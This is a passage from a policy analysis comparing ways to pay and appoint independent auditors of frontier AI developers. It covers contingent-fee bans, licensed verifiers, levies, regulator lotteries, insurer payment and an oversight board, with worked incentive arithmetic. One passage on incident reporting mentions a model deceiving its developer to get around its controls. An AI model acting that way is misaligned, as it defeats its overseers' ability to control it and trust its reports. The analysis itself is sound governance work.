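| Who qualifies? | Any firm that meets a general competence test | Any "independent" auditor or evaluator | A qualified, independent evaluator | A body that an EU state has authorised |
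| Can the developer switch? | Yes, without giving notice | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not apply to two bodies at once |
| Who sees the report? | The public and the state, with redactions | A committee of the developer's board | The AI Office | The provider, and authorities on request |
| Who checks the assessor? | Nobody specified | Nobody specified | The AI Office sees reasons for the choice | The national authority |

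### Why a ban on contingent fees does not go far enough

Illinois's ban on payment by results will let auditors keep their fees after an unfavourable report. This removes the worst version of issuer-pays, which rating agencies worked under before 2008. But the ban may not change current practice much, since OpenAI already says it never makes payment to outside assessors depend on their findings.

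What remains is the hope of being hired again. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $400,000 from each yearly audit of a developer. If it is lenient, it has a 90% chance of keeping the client each year. If it is strict, the chance is 60%. With a yearly chance *q* of renewal, the expected number of further audits is

*q* + *q*² + *q*³ + … = *q* ÷ (1 − *q*).

The lenient auditor can expect nine more audits and the strict one 1.5. Leniency is worth the difference of 7.5 audits, or $3 million ignoring interest, even though every fee is flat. A developer would clearly break the Illinois law by offering a $3 million bonus for a favourable report, but it would create the same incentive if it tended to keep agreeable auditors.

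A court might decide that an explicit promise to renew an auditor's contract counts as a payment conditioned on the result. But a client can put pressure on an auditor without making such a promise. At Brumadinho, one of TÜV SÜD's engineers said he felt pressured by just a question.

An auditor will weigh that $3 million against the chance of exposure. If exposure would cost it $10 million in lost business, the chance has to be above 30% to keep the auditor honest. Illinois has no backchecks, and the company may control most of the evidence, so exposure would probably depend on an insider or a serious incident. In most years, neither seems likely enough to raise the chance above 30%.

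Limiting how long an auditor may serve reduces the value of being rehired. With the same figures, a ten-year limit like the one in the Digital Services Act would cut the gain from leniency to about $1.6 million, and a three-year limit to $300,000. This calculation overstates the benefit of rotation, because an auditor can also use a reputation for leniency to win new clients. Gujarat's three-year limit did not keep its auditors honest.

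A developer can also reward an auditor with other work, as Vale could at Brumadinho. If the ban on financial interests doesn't cover consulting, a developer could pay a flat fee for the audit and give the same firm a much larger contract to install software or design controls.

For now, a shortage of qualified auditors may protect strict ones better than the law does. Six companies are looking to hire an auditor by the end of December, and few firms know enough about frontier models to do the work well, so an auditor with other offers can risk losing a client. This protection will weaken as larger accounting and cybersecurity firms enter the market, which the accord's loose definition of an auditor makes easy.

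## Proposals to change who pays and appoints AI evaluators

Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress on other ways of paying AI auditors by the end of 2026, before the market grew much larger. They listed an industry levy, a funding pool run by a regulator, payment by insurers and payment by business customers, but recommended none of them because there was so little evidence. No study comparing the four for AI appears to have come out since, though two proposals have. In June, Anthropic (2026) suggested pooled funding and random assignment in a policy framework. A month later, Weil (2026) argued in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that insurers should hire the auditors.

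Legislators have mostly taken up another idea, in which a government licenses private evaluators and developers choose among them.

| Proposal | Who collects the money? | Who picks the evaluator? | What follows a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | The verifier, from the developer | The developer | No certificate, though the developer can try another verifier |
| Industry levy | A separate fund, from all developers | The fund | Publication, unless a law adds a penalty |
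| Regulator's pool | The regulator | The regulator, perhaps by lot | A fine or a halt, if the regulator has those powers |
| Insurer payment | The insurer, through premiums | The insurer | A higher premium, new conditions or no cover |
| Customer payment | The evaluator, from business customers | The customers | Lost sales |
| Government institute | The government, through taxes | Nobody, since the institute does the work | Whatever the law provides |
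| Oversight board | The auditor, from the developer | The developer | The board can punish an auditor that hides it |

### Licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) that governments license several private regulators and require each AI company to buy the services of one. The government sets the outcomes the regulators must achieve, and each regulator works out the technical requirements and oversees the companies that hire it. The government monitors the results and can withdraw the licence of a regulator that falls short. Hadfield and Clark developed the proposal further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

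The attraction is that someone other than the developer would write detailed rules. The 2026 revision of Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* compares AI with toys. Canada's toy rules specify how far a flame may travel across a doll's fabric in seven seconds, while the main international standard for managing AI leaves each business to set its own objectives and work out the technical detail. Hadfield and Clark don't want industry standards bodies to fill this gap, because the choices are partly political and most of the engineers on the committees work for companies that will use the standards. Their plan would address a weakness of the Illinois law, under which an auditor holds each company to a framework that the company wrote.

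Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, developers would choose their regulator, and a regulator that nobody chose would have no income. Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators would not compete on quality, because every licence would require the outcomes that the government had set, leaving only price and convenience. This would work if the government could measure outcomes quickly and accurately, since a lenient regulator would then lose its licence before it gained much business. If measurement is slow or vague, the licence is only an entry requirement, like the one TÜV Rheinland had met when it certified PIP.

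A California bill, SB 813, originally let the state attorney general designate private certifiers, whose certificates would have given developers a defence against most lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This would have given developers a much stronger incentive to shop among certifiers. For a developer expecting $50 million in claims, a certificate that blocked them would be worth up to $50 million, many times any plausible fee. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), warned of a "race to the bottom" among certifiers competing for clients and doubted that the attorney general could monitor them. Each certifier was also supposed to audit its own independence. According to the analysis, Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, considered itself one of the few organisations likely to qualify.

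By July 2026 the bill had changed a great deal and would have set up a state commission to write two levels of safety standard, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The governor signed a more modest version on 9 September. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 2028 to draw up criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to use one, and an audit is relevant evidence in court but doesn't settle the case. The verifier may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result.

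Removing the legal shield reduced the reward for shopping, but developers still choose their assessor, and California dropped the provision meant to control shopping. The 2025 bill let the attorney general revoke a certifier's designation if a certified model caused significant harm. Under the final law, the agency must consider conflicts of interest, misstatements, poor records and similar failings when it suspends a verifier, but the list doesn't include harm from the models the verifier assessed.

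According to Weil, Connecticut has a pilot scheme for up to five such organisations, whose certificates help a company in court but do not fully protect it.

Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* predicts that competition will produce "a race to the top on evaluations", and its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes developers opting in to earn a signal that others trust. This could happen if buyers could recognise a rigorous verifier and cared enough to insist on one. Weil gives the example of UL, a product-testing company whose mark is respected even though manufacturers pay for the tests, mainly because a faulty toaster might electrocute the person who bought it. A business that buys an AI model has much less reason to worry about a cyberattack that someone else carries out with it.

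### Can a government measure the outcomes?

*Regulatory Markets* gives the example of banking, where a government could require private regulators to meet a target for access to credit. Officials could check that target by counting loans every year, but they can't count catastrophes in the same way.

Suppose a strict regulator and a lenient one each oversee three developers. Each developer has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year under the strict regulator and a 1% chance under the lenient one. After ten years, the probability of a clean record is 0.995³⁰, or 86%, for the strict regulator and 0.99³⁰, or 74%, for the lenient one. Most likely both will have clean records, and the government will have learned almost nothing about which regulator is stricter. If a catastrophe occurs, the government can withdraw the regulator's licence only after the harm is done.

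A government would have to use more frequent events as a substitute. Under Anthropic's framework, developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, including the theft of a model and cases in which a model deceives the developer to get around its controls. A private regulator whose clients had many such incidents would deserve closer scrutiny. But developers report these incidents themselves, and a private regulator that could lose its licence over incident counts would have a reason to interpret the definition of a serious incident narrowly. Nobody knows how well small incidents predict large ones, either.

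Alternatively, officials could retest some of the models themselves. Weil objects that a government with enough expertise to second-guess the verifiers would have little need to outsource the work. He is right that licensing can't make up for a licensor's lack of expertise, and Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need technical expertise of their own. But Weil overstates the problem, because rechecking a sample takes far fewer people than doing every assessment. In Gujarat, a package of changes that included rechecking one reading in five removed most false reports.

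### A levy on developers

An industry levy takes a fixed share of each developer's revenue or spending, and a separate body uses the money to hire evaluators. The rate could be low. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At that pace, a 0.13% levy on Anthropic alone would raise about $88 million a year, enough to cover the UK AI Security Institute's reported annual budget of £66 million (about $87 million at $1.32 to the pound).

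The harder decision is what to base the levy on. Anthropic's revenue a year earlier was only $1.4 billion a quarter, so the same levy would have raised $1.4 million. An evaluator can't hire sensibly on an income that grows twelvefold in a year and might shrink again, so the fund would need reserves. Revenue is also a poor measure for a company that builds a dangerous model before it has much to sell. Anthropic's framework includes such companies among the developers to regulate if they spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A levy on AI revenue would also require someone to decide how much of Google's and Meta's advertising income comes from AI.

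A plan by Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie in Tech Policy Press would charge leading AI companies based on their capital spending. Each would pay about 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million, roughly what a large American company pays for its financial audit. A developer that rents its computers would pay less than one that builds its own data centres, even if they trained similar models.

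Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, choose the assessors and rotate them, partly because competitors who pool money can get into trouble with antitrust law. Their fund would start as a voluntary arrangement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. That is quicker than passing a law, but contributors keep some leverage because they can withdraw, which a compulsory levy would prevent. If six companies contributed equally, any one of them could cut the budget by a sixth by leaving, and the fund's managers would know this when considering an evaluator that company disliked.

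Neither version guarantees access to the models, so the levy also needs a right of access. Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators would have access to unredacted risk reports and the most capable models, and could publish criticism as long as they protected confidential information.

The main constraint would soon be a shortage of evaluators, not money. If an evaluator costs $400,000 a year, including pay, equipment and overheads, $68 million would fund 170 of them for a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole field has a few hundred people. A large levy introduced all at once would mostly raise salaries, and the developers, who want the same people, could outbid the fund. California business groups, including the state Chamber of Commerce, told legislators that the system for auditing AI was "virtually non-existent". They were opposing an audit bill, but they had a point about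 capacity. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, who already have many of the skills and could use the extra income.

### Appointment by a regulator

A regulator could collect the same money and also appoint the evaluators, as the US Senate once wanted a public board to do for credit ratings. Anthropic's framework comes close to this. It names "evaluator shopping" as a risk and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning. The agencies could then randomly assign highly rated evaluators to developers, particularly when the stakes are high.

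A developer's proposal to limit its own choice is notable, but it is tentative. The framework requires only that each developer engage a qualified evaluator, and agencies "could" add random assignment. Rating evaluators on their reasoning avoids having to wait for a catastrophe to judge them. However, evaluators would presumably learn what the raters like, so the ratings would also have to check whether the conclusions were correct.

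One option in the framework is an agency that could seek fines, or stop a developer from releasing further models, if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could also act if the evaluator had too little time or access, or wasn't sufficiently disinterested, so a developer would gain nothing by restricting the evaluation.

The usual objection to a lottery is that it wastes expertise. If officials drew one name from seven organisations that each specialise in a different risk, a biological assessment would go to the biology specialists only one time in seven. Officials would therefore have to draw within each specialism, where there may be only one or two candidates. Random assignment matters because it takes the choice away from the developer, and a regulator can still do that by appointing the only qualified evaluator. But the regulator then can't replace that evaluator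 if it does poor work.

Reassignment also takes time away from evaluation. Suppose an evaluator spends twelve weeks a year with a developer and needs the first three to learn its systems. If the regulator holds a new draw every year, a quarter of the evaluator's time goes to learning. With three-year appointments, the share falls to about 8%. Longer appointments give the evaluator more time to grow friendly with the developer's staff, but the developer still can't reward the evaluator with a renewal.

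Conflicts of interest further reduce the number of available experts, since many own shares in the companies they would assess. Brundage and colleagues propose barring these experts from leading audits of companies whose shares they own, but letting them assist if they disclose their holdings.

Security is a stronger reason for caution. Some tests use a version of a model without its safeguards, and each organisation with access is another target for thieves. A developer that picks its own evaluator can refuse one with weak security, but under a lottery it might have to admit one. Anthropic wants evaluators to meet security requirements that rise with the sensitivity of what they can access. This would favour large organisations, or evaluations on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues describe a technical alternative, secure hardware that protects the developer's model and the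 evaluator's tests from each other. Anthropic and the British institute have tried it, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

### Payment by insurers

Weil, a law professor who co-wrote the Brundage survey, would require every frontier developer to carry liability insurance. The insurer would hire the evaluator, set the premium based on the evaluator's findings, and could demand changes before renewing the policy. It would have reason to avoid being too lenient, because it pays the claims, or too strict, because it could lose the client. Officials would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, but would not have to judge any model themselves.

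Insurers have funded safety testing before. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became UL in 1894, because they were paying for buildings that early electrical wiring burned down. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. According to a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, where Weil is a fellow, an insurer covering most of a neighbourhood gains from fireproofing that no single homeowner would pay for. An insurer with several AI developers as clients might similarly fund safety research that each developer would leave to the others.

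Developers could still shop among insurers, and the one that most underestimated the risk could offer the lowest premium. Unlike a rating agency, an insurer pays for that mistake, so it has a reason to add a margin for error. But it can learn how large the margin should be only if claims arrive often enough.

For the worst risks they won't, and the insurer wouldn't pay most of the loss anyway. Take a policy that covers up to $1 billion:

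| Risk | Chance per year | Damage | Expected damage per year | Expected cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious but ordinary failure | 5% | $200 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million | $1 million |

The catastrophe accounts for ten times as much expected damage as the ordinary failure but only a tenth as much of the insurer's cost. An evaluator working for this insurer would face pressure to focus on ordinary failures, and might assess them very well.

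Weil concedes this and recommends that insurers disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and that public oversight cover risks the premium doesn't reflect. He would also make all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do. This would make more money available for compensation, though he accepts that some disasters would exceed any fund or disable the courts. His best reply is that the precautions against moderate and extreme harm overlap, since better protection against model theft, for example, helps with both. It is less clear that an insurer would pay for research on dangers that have never produced a claim.

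The market for AI liability insurance is also very young. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, premiums for dedicated cover are still negligible, and nobody has publicly shown how to estimate the size and frequency of losses from a model's test scores. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* supports using insurance this way but accepts that insurers can't steer companies well until they can model the risk. Weil points out that insurers covered satellites before any loss records existed. But some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from policies, which suggests that many would rather not sell this cover yet.

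Insurance Thought Leadership also objects that an evaluator isn't independent when it is the insurer. This matters to a second insurer asked to share the risk, which might want its own tests. The objection is weaker from the public's point of view, since the insurer's stake in the result is supposed to keep the evaluation honest.

### Payment by business customers

Hospitals, banks and other businesses that use AI for important work could pay evaluators directly. If 1,000 of them contributed $20,000 each, they would raise $20 million and could choose an evaluator together. A developer that got a bad report would lose sales, which may worry it more than the fines in Illinois.

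This is investor-paid rating in another form, and it has the same free-rider problem. Governments, as large customers, could avoid it, and Brundage and colleagues want them to require audits before buying AI systems. But customers' interests are narrower than the public's. A bank wants to know whether a model makes mistakes with its accounts, and it has less reason to pay for a study of biological weapons. If its regulator required it to use only approved models, the bank might even prefer a generous evaluator, as life insurers seem to prefer generous private ratings.

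### Evaluation by governments

A government institute doesn't depend on developers for fees or future contracts. It can also draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a private evaluator can't easily obtain. Anthropic's framework says that a government agency would ideally be able to do all of the evaluation, and might eventually replace private evaluators.

Even with public funding, the British institute depends on developers' cooperation and has no power to stop a release, so a developer can respond to an unwelcome report by being less helpful next time. Governments also publish little of what they find. Brundage and colleagues say the British institute shares relatively more than others, but they describe even that as limited.

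Political pressure could replace commercial pressure. A government may want its national companies to beat foreign ones, and it may be a large customer of the companies it evaluates. Priorities can also change with an election. Hadfield and Clark note that in January 2025 the Trump administration cancelled its predecessor's executive order on AI and told agencies to review what they had done under it. A levy fixed by law would protect an institute from annual budget fights, but not from ministers who appoint its head. Running evaluations in several countries is a better safeguard, because a government that softened a report would risk being contradicted by another. This works only if developers give proper access to more than one government.

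Public pay scales make recruitment hard too, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues prefer a body that sits between government and industry.

### An auditor of auditors

Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the collapse of Enron. The board inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States and can punish them for poor work. Companies still pay their auditors, but a small, separate levy on companies and brokers already funds the board's checks on audits.

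Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit that would set standards, accredit AI auditors and inspect their work, and could fine them or withdraw their credentials. A government would give final approval to the standards. The nonprofit could pay its staff more than the civil service does. To keep it from serving one government or the industry, they suggest that several countries appoint and remove members of its governing board, and that many members come from outside both AI and auditing.

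Such a board would still let developers choose their auditors, but it would raise the chance that a lenient auditor is exposed. In the earlier example of an auditor hoping for renewal, that chance had to be above 30% to keep the auditor honest. Suppose the board has someone else repeat one audit in five, with the same access, and always recognises leniency in the audits it has repeated. An auditor that is lenient every year then has a 20% chance of exposure in the first year and a 67% chance over five years. With six developers audited yearly, the board would have to repeat only about one audit a year.

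The assumption that the board always recognises leniency is weak, because honest auditors may also disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Brundage and colleagues recommend measuring how often auditors agree when they see the same evidence. Until someone measures this, the board could punish an auditor for ignoring a document or skipping a test, but it would struggle to prove that a generous judgement was dishonest.
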